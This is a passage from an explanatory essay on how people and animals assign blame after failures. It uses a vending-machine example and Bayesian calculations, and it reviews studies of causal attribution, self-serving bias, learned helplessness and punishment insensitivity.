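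If the condition lasts, the first failure shows that either H or A is false, and whichever is false will still be false next time. A second failure is therefore certain, and the person learns nothing from it. They could lose a hundred coins in this machine and still reasonably think it more likely than not that coins work in machines of this kind. But they have no reason to put in a second coin, since the pull of paying here is now −3.

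So a person can keep believing in the means after losing the motivation to use it here and now. That belief still affects what the person does elsewhere. At a second machine of the same kind, whose condition is independent of the first one's, the chance of a soda is 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.37, and paying has a pull of 0.7. Paying there is not a counterexample to Hume, for the same reason that paying at the station after losing coins at the office is not.

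People often don't know whether a condition lasts or varies. Suppose the person thinks the two equally likely. After two failures, the probability that the condition lasts rises to 61%, because a second failure is certain if the fault lasts but not if it varies. H falls to 0.53. However many more coins they lose in this machine, H never falls below 0.44, since a single lasting fault would explain all the losses.

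### When the two beliefs are not on an equal footing

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a more general version of this calculation, which doesn't assume that H and A are independent. Someone who thinks that coins work in these machines may also think that the company maintains them well, so Strevens replaces a with the probability of A given H and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. For a given value of that probability, a belief that starts out strong loses proportionally less after a failure. If the value is 0.6, a failure lowers the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.78, a loss of about an eighth, but from 0.5 to 0.29, a loss of more than two fifths.

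Strevens assumes that a failure affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. The psychologist Samuel Gershman uses Strevens's result in *How to never be wrong* (2018) and remarks that exceptions are probably rare. But in a 2005 reply to Strevens, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that the assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. It requires a failure to be just as likely when H is true and A is false as when H is false.

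This requirement is not met if the wrong condition is a sticky slot that stops only half the coins. A failure is certain if coins don't work, but has a probability of only 0.5 if they work and the slot is sticky. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the probability of H now falls to 0.16/0.36 = 0.44 instead of 0.62. It falls further because the sticky slot, though as likely beforehand as the old fault, makes the loss less likely.

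The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the person is sure that this machine gives out sodas when it is in order, but unsure whether it needs a coin to do so. They think there is a 0.8 chance that coins release the sodas and a 0.2 chance that the machine drops one for anybody who presses the button. They pay, press the button and get nothing. On either view, a machine in order would have delivered a soda, so they should be certain that this one was out of order. Their belief that coins release the sodas should stay at 0.8.

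Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found this pattern in the history of astronomy. After John Couch Adams corrected a mathematical mistake by Laplace in the nineteenth century, Newton's theory could no longer account for how much the moon seemed to be speeding up. The theory's prediction also relied on the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences had no important effect on the earth's rotation. Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. By his calculation, the conflict should have lowered the probability of the theory only to 0.897, but that of the assumption to 0.003.

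Newton's theory survives in Dorling's analysis even if it starts out less probable than the assumption. When he swaps the starting values, the theory falls only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the assumption drops from 0.9 to 0.07. The main reason is that nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling estimates that only 2% of the probability astronomers gave to Newton's theory being false belonged to rivals that could explain the moon's motion without an effect like tidal friction. Abandoning Newton would therefore have done little to explain the observations.

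Dorling's estimates are guesses about what astronomers would have bet, but he shows that the result holds even if the estimates change a lot. They support his conclusion that the more probable of two beliefs need not lose less probability after a failure. In the simple calculation for the vending machine, the more probable belief always loses less, because the failure is explained equally well by H being false or by A being false. Before blaming the belief that coins work, the person should therefore ask what else they would believe about the machine if coins did not work, and whether that would have led them to expect the failure.

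### Do prior beliefs justify the blame?

Two people can see the same machine fail once, calculate correctly, and still blame different beliefs because they started with different probabilities. If the first starts with h = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the failure changes the probability of H to 0.62 and of A to 0.23, so this person mainly blames the conditions. If the second starts with h = 0.6 and a = 0.8, the two results are swapped, and this person mainly blames the coins.

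Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, objects that a Bayesian who treats these probabilities as only degrees of belief gives no reason to blame one belief more than the other. Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, also argues that the Bayesian approach doesn't settle which hypothesis scientists ought to blame, although scientists often find out which one is at fault.

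The objection is right that consistency alone isn't enough, because Bayes' rule describes how each person should change their mind but doesn't justify where they started. The objection has less force when the starting points rest on evidence. If the company's repair records show that four machines in ten are out of order on an average day, then 0.6 is a better value for a than 0.8, and the second person should change theirs. Such evidence is harder to find for the probability of a scientific theory. Sober asks, for example, what the probability of Newton's theory would be if there were seven planets, and there is no record of past cases to consult.

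Sober's alternative uses only likelihoods, meaning how probable the observation is given each combination of hypotheses. He imagines testing a man called Newman for tuberculosis with one of two kits, without knowing which. In trials, the first kit gave a positive result for 997 out of 1,000 people with tuberculosis and for 2 out of 1,000 without it. For the second kit, the numbers were 990 and 5. Newman tests positive. This result is about 500 times as likely if he has tuberculosis as if he doesn't with the first kit, and about 200 times as likely with the second. So it is strong evidence that he has tuberculosis, whichever kit was used.

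The result is much less informative about the kit. If Newman has tuberculosis, the positive result very slightly favours the first kit, and if he doesn't, it favours the second by 5 to 2. Someone who doesn't know whether Newman has tuberculosis can't tell which kit the result favours. Sober concludes that one observation can bear differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary assumption. His argument doesn't require a prior probability for either.

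This refutes the claim that evidence must always affect both beliefs in the same way. But it doesn't help with the simplest vending machine, where the likelihoods are symmetrical. If A is true, the failure counts against H, and if A is false, the failure doesn't count for or against H. The same is true with H and A swapped. Sober accepts that some cases are like this. In such a case, if a person has no idea how common each fault is, they have no reason to blame one belief more than the other and should look for more information.

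### How excuses can make a belief hard to refute

Gershman applies this mathematics to ordinary thinking. People often keep a belief after events seem to refute it, and psychologists usually put this down to mental shortcuts or wishful thinking. Gershman argues that a perfectly rational person could do the same if they had suitable auxiliary assumptions to blame. He gives three conditions under which this would happen:

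- The person starts with a strong belief in the central claim, here that coins work.
- They expect only a few of the possible background explanations to have much probability. Gershman calls this sparsity. After a failure, they can discard any explanation that would have led them to expect a soda, and most of the probability goes to the few that remain.
- They expect causes to work almost without exception, so that each remaining explanation makes the failure nearly certain. Gershman calls this determinism.

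The sticky slot stopped only half the coins, so it explained the failure less well than a dead power supply, which always causes failure. The belief that coins work therefore lost more credence when the alternative explanation was a sticky slot.

Gershman gives some evidence that people think in these ways. In one study, people suggested rules for picking out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and 83% of the rules covered no more than a fifth of the numbers. In another, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was stopping it, rather than accepting that it was unreliable. The second study is closer to the vending machine example because the children were explaining a failure. The evidence for determinism also seems stronger in general. Gershman cites one experiment that supported determinism but not sparsity, although others suggest that people's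 judgements about causes depend on both.

Gershman does not claim that people are rational in this way. Wishful thinking could explain many of the same findings. To test his account, researchers would have to measure separately which explanations people consider, how probable they find each one beforehand and how well they think each predicts the failure. He wrote in 2018 that nobody had done this systematically. But his argument shows that holding on to a belief after a failure is not necessarily irrational. Researchers have also directly studied how people learn from failures they can blame on something else.

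Enough failures can weaken even a strong belief. Suppose someone is 99% sure that coins work and thinks the conditions have a 0.6 chance of being right on each attempt. If the conditions vary independently, each failure multiplies the odds that coins work by 0.4. Five failures therefore lower the odds from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 1, and the person should now think coins are about as likely to work as not. To remain nearly certain, they would need one excuse that covers all five failures, such as a machine that was unplugged throughout, because five separate excuses, each with a probability of 0.4, have only about a 1% chance of all being true. Gershman describes a similar difficulty for conspiracy theories, in which each doubtful excuse needs another doubtful excuse to support it.

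### How to tell a good excuse from an ad hoc one

Philosophers call an assumption ad hoc when someone introduces it just to protect a belief from contrary evidence. But some of these assumptions turn out to be true. In the mid-1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

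Gershman thinks "ad hoc" is just a label for an assumption that had a low probability beforehand but would make the evidence very likely, and that whether such an assumption is good or bad depends entirely on those two quantities. The person at the machine can therefore start by asking how likely the excuse seemed before they paid. If they gave a jammed slot a probability of only 0.01, then a was 0.99, and one failure should lower the probability of H from 0.8 to 0.04. If they instead decide after losing the coin that such machines jam 40% of the time, and use that figure to update H, its probability falls only to 0.62. But they have then counted the same failure twice, once as evidence that jams are common and again as evidence about H. They would not be counting it twice if the failure had reminded them of something they already knew, such as that the machine had jammed all last week.

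An agent should also compare the excuse with giving up the belief. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. When living standards rose instead, a Marxist could say that workers had more power than Marx supposed. But Dorling thinks that this excuse would have seemed very improbable to Marx, and that rival theories had predicted the rise. Marx's theory should therefore lose much of its credibility, unlike Newton's, whose rivals had no better explanation of the moon's motion.

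The most useful step is often to test the blamed assumption separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions as well as the theories they support, and use the results to decide what to do. Gershman describes a case from the 1920s, when Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain materials gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick then found that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present, which showed that their reports were unreliable.

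Suppose the person with h = 0.8 and a = 0.6 has lost one coin, which lowered their confidence in H to 0.62, and can then find out for certain whether the conditions were right. If the conditions were wrong, the coin would have failed anyway, so the loss was no evidence against H and their confidence returns to 0.8. If the conditions were right, H must be false and their confidence falls to zero. From the person's point of view, the excuse that the conditions were wrong has a 0.77 probability of holding up, so checking it carries a 0.23 risk of having to give up H altogether.

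Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking them apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. Someone at a vending machine is often closer to the watchmaker, because they can look for a power light, ask the next customer or try the coin in another machine. Each check relies on further assumptions, since the other machine might be faulty too. But if the coin works there and the first machine then rejects several other coins, the person has little reason to keep blaming the coin.

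## Do people learn less from failures they attribute to other causes?

If the thirsty person pays and sees someone else grab the can, the loss gives them no reason to think worse of the machine. But often they won't see what happened, and may know only that a thief hangs around the machine and that their soda is missing. By Bayes' rule, they should then lower their estimate of the machine only in proportion to the probability that it was at fault. In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, to test whether people learn this way.

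### Learning from gold and rocks

The participants imagined mining for gold. On each trial they chose between two mines of different colours, one better than the other, and found either gold or rocks. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, the yellow mine yields gold 30% of the time and the green one 70%, and the participants have to discover this by digging.

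Sometimes a hidden bandit swapped the gold for rocks, or a hidden tycoon left extra gold. The participants knew which of the two might interfere, but not whether he had done so on a particular trial.

In the bandit's territory, gold can come only from the mine, while rocks may come from the mine or the bandit. Gold is therefore better evidence about the mine, and a rational learner should learn more from it. In the tycoon's territory, rocks are the better evidence, because only gold may come from the tycoon. The participants showed both patterns. They learned less from outcomes they thought the character had caused, though they still learned something, whether or not they knew how often he interfered.

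The result matters for the dispute about whether people learn more from good news than from bad, because some people who seem to ignore bad news may just believe that something other than their choice often causes it.

Dorfman and colleagues explained the pattern by adding one term to the usual prediction-error rule:

**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate) × P(the mine produced the outcome)**

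The last term is a weight between 0 and 1, which the learner calculates from how often the character interferes and how good the mine seems. Suppose the bandit interferes on 30% of trials and the learner thinks a mine yields gold 70% of the time. In the bandit's territory, the probability of getting rocks from the mine is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of getting them from the bandit is 0.3. The weight is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.3) = 0.41.

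| Where and what | Weight if the mine seems good (0.7) | Weight if the mine seems poor (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit's territory, rocks | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Bandit's territory, gold | 1 | 1 |
| Tycoon's territory, rocks | 1 | 1 |
| Tycoon's territory, gold | 0.62 | 0.41 |

With a learning rate of 0.2, getting rocks from the good mine lowers the estimate for that mine from 0.7 to 0.56 in the tycoon's territory, but only to 0.64 in the bandit's.

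We can apply the same rule to a vending machine that seems to work four times in five, with a thief who takes the soda on 30% of occasions. The first loss has a weight of 0.32 and lowers the machine's estimated reliability from 0.8 to 0.75. Without the thief, the estimate would fall to 0.64. As losses continue, the machine seems less reliable, so more of each new loss is attributed to it. By the eighth loss the weight has risen to 0.58, although the thief still takes the soda just as often.

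The person's estimate of the chance that the machine delivers a soda stays above 0.3 until the tenth loss, compared with the fifth if there is no thief. But they should stop paying after the seventh, because they get a soda only if the machine delivers one and the thief doesn't take it, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.29. If they then hear that the police have caught the thief, paying has a pull of 0.41 × 10 − 3 = 1.1 and they should start again. This complication doesn't arise at the mines, because the bandit affects both mines equally and the participants have to choose one of them.

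### Looking for the weighted error in the brain

In *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues (2021) had 31 people do a version of the task in a brain scanner. The better mine in each pair yielded gold 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and the character interfered on 9 of every 30 trials. After each outcome, participants said whether they thought he had interfered. Consistent with the task's structure, they suspected the bandit more after rocks and the tycoon more after gold.

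A model that weighted errors by their probable cause described participants' choices better than a model with four learning rates, for good and bad outcomes in each territory. The cause-weighting model did best when it used each participant's average suspicion of the character rather than the true figure of 30%.

The researchers then looked for prediction errors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from reward. Activity in its lower part better fitted the ordinary errors, while activity further up and back better fitted the weighted errors. Activity in two areas of the right cortex, the anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus, tracked how much a participant should have credited the outcome to their own choice. If the brain keeps both kinds of error, a theft might register as a full disappointment while hardly changing the value of the choice.

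The evidence for two separate signals is fairly weak, because the weighted and unweighted errors had a correlation of 0.81. When the researchers put both into one analysis, they found no region that responded distinctly to either. The signals separated only when the researchers compared two analyses at each point in the striatum. Good outcomes also nearly always came with positive errors in this task, so the lower striatum may have responded to the gold itself. The behavioural results don't depend on these brain analyses.

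### Children who blame the robber but mark down the mine

Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age*, found that most children who blame a robber for their rocks still think worse of the mine. They gave the mining task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. A robber sometimes replaced the gold in both mines with rocks, a millionaire sometimes put gold in both, and a sheriff sometimes put in gold or rocks at random.

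People of all ages blamed rocks most often on the robber, less often on the sheriff and rarely on the millionaire, and the order was reversed for gold. Children suspected interference more often than adults did, but they too understood what each character was doing.

The choices of adults (18 to 25) and adolescents (13 to 17) fitted models that discount outcomes the character probably caused, though adolescents' discounting followed their stated beliefs less closely. The choices of children aged 7 to 12 best fitted the simplest model, which has a single learning rate and ignores who was present. These children could say that the robber had probably taken the gold, but they still treated the rocks as evidence against the mine.

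This mistake does the most harm when the interference is hostile. With the probabilities from the scanner study, someone who always digs in the better mine will find rocks 51% of the time in the robber's territory and 21% of the time in the millionaire's. A child who blames the mine for all those rocks will keep losing confidence in the right choice. The younger participants did learn better in the millionaire's territory than in the others.

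*The hidden agent of decision making*, a blog post about the study, describes this as a dissociation in children's understanding of their control over the environment. One possible explanation is that the children used a model of the territory to answer the question about the robber, but learned the value of each mine from its payoffs alone, which is model-free learning. Or they may have been too unsure of their answers to rely on them. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a child was certain about the robber or guessing.

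In either case, telling a learner what caused a failure may not restore their interest in the means. A child at the vending machine might agree that a thief took the soda and still prefer not to use that machine again.

### Learning about one's own skill

Some means work only if the person is good enough at using them. Someone who keeps losing at a claw machine has to decide whether they are bad at the game or the machine is rigged. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, studied such judgements in healthy online participants learning a difficult computer game. The researchers repeatedly asked them how skilled they thought they were and what had caused their wins and losses.

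The participants changed their estimate of their skill more after results they attributed to themselves than after results they attributed to something else. That estimate also seemed to influence how they explained their results. The more skilled they thought they were, the more credit they took for wins and the less blame they accepted for losses.

These two tendencies can make a mistaken belief persist. Zamfir and Dayan simulated 100 artificial players with the same starting belief and the same sequence of wins and losses. The players learned at a rate of 0.1 from results they attributed to themselves and 0.05 from the rest. Only their attributions varied by chance, but their beliefs about their skill diverged.

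Suppose a player wins half its games but expects to win 73% of them. With this simulation's settings, it attributes 88% of its wins to itself but only 12% of its losses. Its skill estimate, on the model's own scale, falls by an average of about 0.008 per game, compared with about 0.017 if its attributions didn't depend on its belief about its skill. The player still loses its overconfidence, but it takes more than twice as long. With other settings, small early differences between the players grew instead of fading.

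### Why bad results can be both excused and influential

Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, asked 64 university students to estimate things like the height of houses and the weight of animals. Before each question, the students predicted how well they would do compared with other people, and afterwards they got a fake score. Depending on the category, most of these scores were either better or worse than the student expected.

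In half the categories, the experimenters warned that the computer might have altered the score, and the students said each time whether they thought it had. The researchers found three things:

- The students changed their expectations about half as much after a score they blamed on the computer as after one they took to be genuine.
- They blamed the computer more often for scores that were worse than expected. The difference was about 5 percentage points, after allowing for how extreme the scores were.
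- They nevertheless learned more from worse-than-expected scores. The median learning rate was 0.24 for these and 0.11 for better-than-expected ones.

The last two findings are compatible, even though we might expect people who excuse their failures to be less affected by them. An excuse reduces the effect of a score, but it doesn't determine how large that effect would have been without the excuse. The table shows how far a student with these typical values would move their expectation after a score 20 points away from it. It omits a small correction the researchers made for scores near the ends of the scale.

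| Score | Taken as genuine | Blamed on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points better than expected | up 2.2 points | up 1.1 points |
| 20 points worse than expected | down 4.8 points | down 2.4 points |

Bad scores that students blamed on the computer had slightly more effect than good scores that they accepted. So even a student who blamed the computer for every bad score and no good ones would learn slightly more from the bad ones. A difference of 5 percentage points in how often students blamed the computer is far too small to reverse this pattern.

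Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on other things. These results show that someone can have this bias and still become too pessimistic. They don't conflict with the evidence that people learn more from good news in bandit tasks, because those tasks concern the options people have chosen, while this task concerns their own ability.

Students with more depressive symptoms or lower self-esteem leaned further towards learning from bad scores. Those with lower self-esteem also had a weaker self-serving bias. The correlation was stronger for self-esteem (0.44) than for depressive symptoms (−0.26). The students were not psychiatric patients.

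### A good choice, badly carried out

A person who presses the wrong button on a soda machine and gets no soda is at fault, but the machine works as well as it did before. So blaming oneself for a failure is a reason to value the means less only if one blames the choice of means rather than the way one carried it out.

In 2016 Samuel McDougle and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in a bandit task. When people chose by pressing a key, they preferred an option that gave small rewards often to one that gave larger rewards rarely. Their preference reversed when they chose by reaching for a target, so that an unrewarded trial looked like a miss.

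We would expect this if people partly ignore failures that look like their own misses. Suppose one option gives 1 point 80% of the time and another gives 4 points 20% of the time, so each averages 0.8 points per try. A learner who ignores half the failures will think the first succeeds 89% of the time and the second 33%. The first then seems to be worth 0.89 points per try and the second 1.33, so ignoring failures favors the option that fails more often.

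In a further experiment, McDougle and colleagues told people that their actual movements had no effect on the outcomes, but still showed them what looked like misses. People still preferred the riskier option. They discounted these failures even though they didn't believe their own movements had caused them. The children in the mining task believed that the robber had caused the failures, but did not discount them. How much people learn from a failure can therefore differ from what their stated explanation of it would suggest.

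People often find it hard to tell their own errors from bad luck. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (2025), Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues gave 66 people 800 milliseconds to hit each of a series of cartoon moles on a touchscreen. For some stretches, the feedback depended on how close to the centre they hit, and for others it was random. The rule changed without warning, after 28 trials on average. After each hit, the players said which rule they thought applied, and they were right 65% of the time.

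The researchers analysed the 51 players who did better than chance and varied their confidence ratings. These players said the feedback reflected their skill more often when it was good than when it was bad. A small part of this difference was justified, because good feedback was slightly more common when skill counted (56% of trials against 50%). If the two rules are equally likely beforehand and we ignore where the player hit, good feedback raises the probability that skill counts to 53%, and bad feedback lowers it to 47%.

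Okamoto and colleagues considered two explanations for the rest. The players might give too little weight to bad feedback, or they might overestimate their aim. Someone who thinks a poor hit was a good one will be surprised by bad feedback, and may conclude that the feedback is random. That reasoning is sound, but it starts from a mistaken view of their own ability. The researchers' modelling suggested that both a distorted view of ability and a bias towards positive feedback played a part.

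Players aimed closer to the centre after bad feedback than after good, even when they had just said the feedback was random. Okamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the players weren't adjusting strategically. But a player who is right about the feedback only 65% of the time has some reason to aim better anyway, since doing so takes little effort and may matter.

### Does the attribution cause the change in learning?

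In the larger of the 2019 experiments, people were slightly more likely to repeat a choice after a loss they blamed on the hidden character than after one they blamed on themselves, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. We would expect blame and repetition to go together even if blame had no effect on learning, because a person who already thinks well of a mine has more reason to blame the bandit for rocks (a probability of 0.59, against 0.38 for a mine that seems poor) and is also more likely to choose that mine again.

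The same problem affects every result that relies on what participants said about single trials. Zamfir and Dayan deliberately did not manipulate attributions and only recorded them. Mayer and colleagues also only recorded attributions when they found that scores blamed on the computer had half the effect. A student who finds a score unbelievable may both ignore it and call it fake, and students did call extreme scores fake more often.

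The experiments in which researchers controlled the available explanations give better causal evidence. Dorfman and colleagues varied whether a bandit or a tycoon was present, and this changed whether people learned more from gold or from rocks. But the bandit's territory also produced more rocks, so participants differed in their experience as well as their beliefs.

Mayer and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planning the scores the same way whether or not the computer was supposed to interfere. When interference was impossible, expectations for the good and bad categories moved apart by 0.57 points per trial, or about 11 points over 20 trials. When it was possible, they moved apart by only 0.05 points per trial, which could easily be chance. The warning about the computer was the only planned difference, so it probably made people learn less from the scores.

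McDougle and colleagues also controlled whether failures looked like misses, so their result is causal too, but it concerns how a failure looks more than what people believe about it. None of these experiments shows that a particular judgement about a particular failure changes what a person learns from it. Researchers could test that by telling participants, after randomly chosen trials, that the computer had interfered.

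### When blame spreads to other means

In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel, while dogs in the second could do nothing to stop it. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most dogs in the first group learned to jump, but most in the second lay down and endured the shocks.

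Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They thought the second group had learned that nothing it did affected when a shock ended, and had carried this belief over to the barrier.

People also fail at things they can't control, but some give up only on that one thing and others on nearly everything. In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale proposed that how widely people give up depends on how they explain the failure. They may see the cause as internal or external, lasting or temporary, and general or specific to one kind of situation. A bent coin or a broken machine is a specific cause, so blaming either shouldn't put the thirsty person off the next machine. But if they conclude "I'm hopeless with machines", they are blaming something lasting and general, and may also give up on ticket machines and parking meters.

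Suppose this conclusion halves the person's estimated chance of success at every machine. For a soda machine that works four times in five and charges 3, the pull falls from 5 to 1, so they would still use it. But for an equally reliable machine that charges 5, the pull falls from 3 to −1, so they would stop using it even if they had never lost a coin there.

In this example the person blames themselves, and according to the 1978 account, this damages their self-esteem. But people can generalize just as widely from a failure they blame on an outside cause. Someone who decides that companies rig all their machines has as much reason to stop paying, and can keep their self-esteem.

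This theory treats the way a person explains events as a fairly stable trait. Zamfir and Dayan point out that much of the research behind it used questionnaires about imaginary events, and that tests of such theories have often given inconclusive or contradictory results. They also describe an experiment in which people tried to solve anagrams, some of which had no solution. Afterwards, patients with depression or mania blamed themselves more for bad events than before, but healthy people did not. So failure can change how a person explains later failures, just as those explanations can change how the person responds to failure.

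In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that their original account of the animals was backwards. Long exposure to something bad produces passivity by default, not through learning, by activating the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. Animals can instead learn that they have control. When they have control, part of the prefrontal cortex detects it and suppresses the passive response.

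On the new account, a dog that lies still may have no belief about whether jumping works. The 1978 theory could still be true of people, who do explain their failures and may act on their explanations. But the dogs are no longer evidence that agents give up because they learn that nothing they do works. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If someone has given up because they think they are hopeless with machines, persuading them that only one machine was broken might get them to try again, whereas someone who is passive by default would need to use a machine and get a soda.

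## Why do some people and animals keep using a means that fails or harms them?

Someone who keeps paying a broken machine may have good reason to excuse its failures, but people and animals also persist with means that harm them when they have no such reason. Suppose the thirsty person buys soda from two machines side by side, and the soda from one sometimes causes a stomach ache an hour later. To stop using that machine, they have to work out where the aches come from, decide to use only the other machine, and stick to that decision when they are thirsty. Whichever step they fail at, an onlooker will see them keep using both machines.

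The onlooker might think this person doesn't mind stomach aches, or likes soda too much to care. Psychologists have offered similar explanations for people who seem insensitive to punishment. To test these explanations, researchers have to measure how much someone dislikes the harm and wants the reward, and separately, what they know about the cause of the harm.

### Rats that fear a shock but keep causing it

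Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, did this with 48 rats. The rats first learned to press two levers for food. Both levers kept producing food, but about once a minute, pressing one of them also turned on a ten-second signal that ended in a shock to the feet. Pressing the other lever turned on a different, harmless signal. The rats spent an hour a day with these levers for six days.

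The experimenters used each rat's lever pressing to measure three things. Its pressing before the shocks began, and its later pressing of the harmless lever, showed how hard it worked for food. If it pressed less while the shock signal was on, it was afraid of the shock. If it pressed the harmful lever less when there was no signal, it had learned to avoid causing the shock.

By this last measure, 15 rats were sensitive to punishment and 33 were not. The two groups had worked equally hard for food before the shocks began, and they were equally afraid of the signal. The experimenters strengthened the shocks for rats that kept pressing, but differences in shock strength did not explain which rats learned. So the insensitive rats were neither indifferent to the shock nor unusually keen on food.

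These rats pressed both levers a little less than before, as rats do when they are shocked regardless of what they do. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues think the rats probably never learned that pressing one of the levers led to shocks, but accept that some may have learned this and been unable to hold back from that lever. The rats can't have been generally unable to hold back, because they stopped pressing when the signal came on.

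### People who know the danger but not what brings it

People can report what they think causes a harm. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 135 psychology students played a game called "Planets and Pirates". They clicked on two planets to trade, and half the clicks on either planet earned 100 points. After six minutes, one click in five on one planet began to bring a pirate ship, which attacked six seconds later and took 20% of the player's points. One click in five on the other planet brought a ship that did nothing.

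By the end, 43 players had moved to the safe planet, while 92 were still clicking on both planets about equally. The two groups had clicked at similar rates overall and disliked the attacks equally. The 92 liked the rewards slightly less than the 43 did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greed had kept them on the harmful planet. They also knew which ship attacked, but they were much worse at saying which planet brought which ship.

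To judge how dangerous a planet is, a player can combine these beliefs:

**P(attack given click) = P(pirate ship given click) × P(attack given pirate ship) + P(other ship given click) × P(attack given other ship)**

Suppose two players both think that a click has a 20% chance of bringing a ship, and that pirate ships attack 90% of the time and other ships 10% of the time. The first player knows that the harmful planet brings only pirate ships and the safe planet only other ships. For this player, a click on the harmful planet has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of causing an attack, and a click on the safe planet has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance. The second player thinks that each planet brings both kinds of ship equally often. For this player, a click on either planet has a 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 chance of causing an attack, so there is no reason to prefer one.

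When Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues did this calculation with the players' own answers, the results closely matched how dangerous the players said each planet was. This was true of both groups, so the insensitive players were reasoning well enough from a false belief.

The players' answers about which planet caused attacks predicted their group correctly 85% of the time. Calling everyone insensitive would have been right 68% of the time, so the answers helped, but they leave some people unexplained. Players could sometimes spend 50 points on a shield when a ship appeared. The sensitive players used it more against the pirate ship, while the insensitive players did not clearly favour it against either ship, even though they knew which one attacked. Some of these players may therefore have had trouble using what they knew, in addition to trouble learning.

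### What happens when someone tells them

If people persist because they don't know what is harming them, they should stop once they find out. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this in three experiments with the same game. After nine minutes of attacks, the researchers told the players which planet was attracting the pirates. The players had to pass a short quiz on this before a final three-minute round. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, repeated the test with people aged 18 to 63 from 24 countries.

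Both teams sorted the players into three groups. "Sensitive" players avoided the harmful planet before anyone told them about it, "unaware" players avoided it only afterwards, and "compulsive" players kept clicking on it even then. "Compulsive" describes only their behavior and does not mean that they had a disorder.

| Experiment | Players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
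| 2023, first | 167 | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
| 2023, second | 143 | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| 2023, third | 94 | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |
| 2025 | 267 | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

Of the 300 players in the 2023 experiments who had failed to learn from the attacks, 191 (64%) changed their behaviour when they heard the facts. They then avoided the harmful planet as effectively as the sensitive players did. This is good evidence that these players had lacked only the knowledge, and that their earlier answers about the planets were not just excuses for their behaviour.

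The exact shares may not hold outside the game. The researchers excluded almost half of the 775 students who took part in 2023 for failing attention checks or answering questions too quickly or too slowly. The shares also depend on how often the harm occurs.

### Why rare harms are harder to learn from

In the second experiment of 2023, the chance that a click brought a ship was 10%, 20% or 40%. More players learned to avoid the harmful planet when attacks were frequent, but frequent attacks also took more of their points. So the third experiment kept the average loss at 4% of a player's points per click in both groups. One group had a 10% chance of an attack that took 40% of their points, and the other had a 40% chance of an attack that took 10%. Players who faced the rare, severe attacks were still less likely to be sensitive and more likely to be compulsive. Zeng and colleagues found the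 same. In the first experiment, a delay of up to three seconds between the click and the ship made no clear difference.

Rare stomach aches give a person much less evidence for telling the machines apart than frequent ones do, even when the average harm is the same. An ache with a harm of 80 after one soda in ten and an ache with a harm of 20 after four sodas in ten both average 8 per soda, so either one lowers the pull of the machine from 5 to 0.8 × (10 − 8) − 3 = −1.4. But after five sodas from the bad machine, the chance of having had no ache is 59% if aches are rare and only 8% if they are frequent.

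This explains why people fail to discover a rare harm, but not why telling them about it helps less. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that people may discount information that conflicts with what they already believe. A player who has clicked on a planet dozens of times, mostly without an attack, may find it hard to accept that clicking on it leads to attacks.

Some compulsive players may also have thought they were doing well. Among players with the 20% chance, the compulsive ones gained 272 points on average in the last round before they were told, while the unaware ones lost 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in which group a player belonged to.

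### Knowing the cause and keeping the plan

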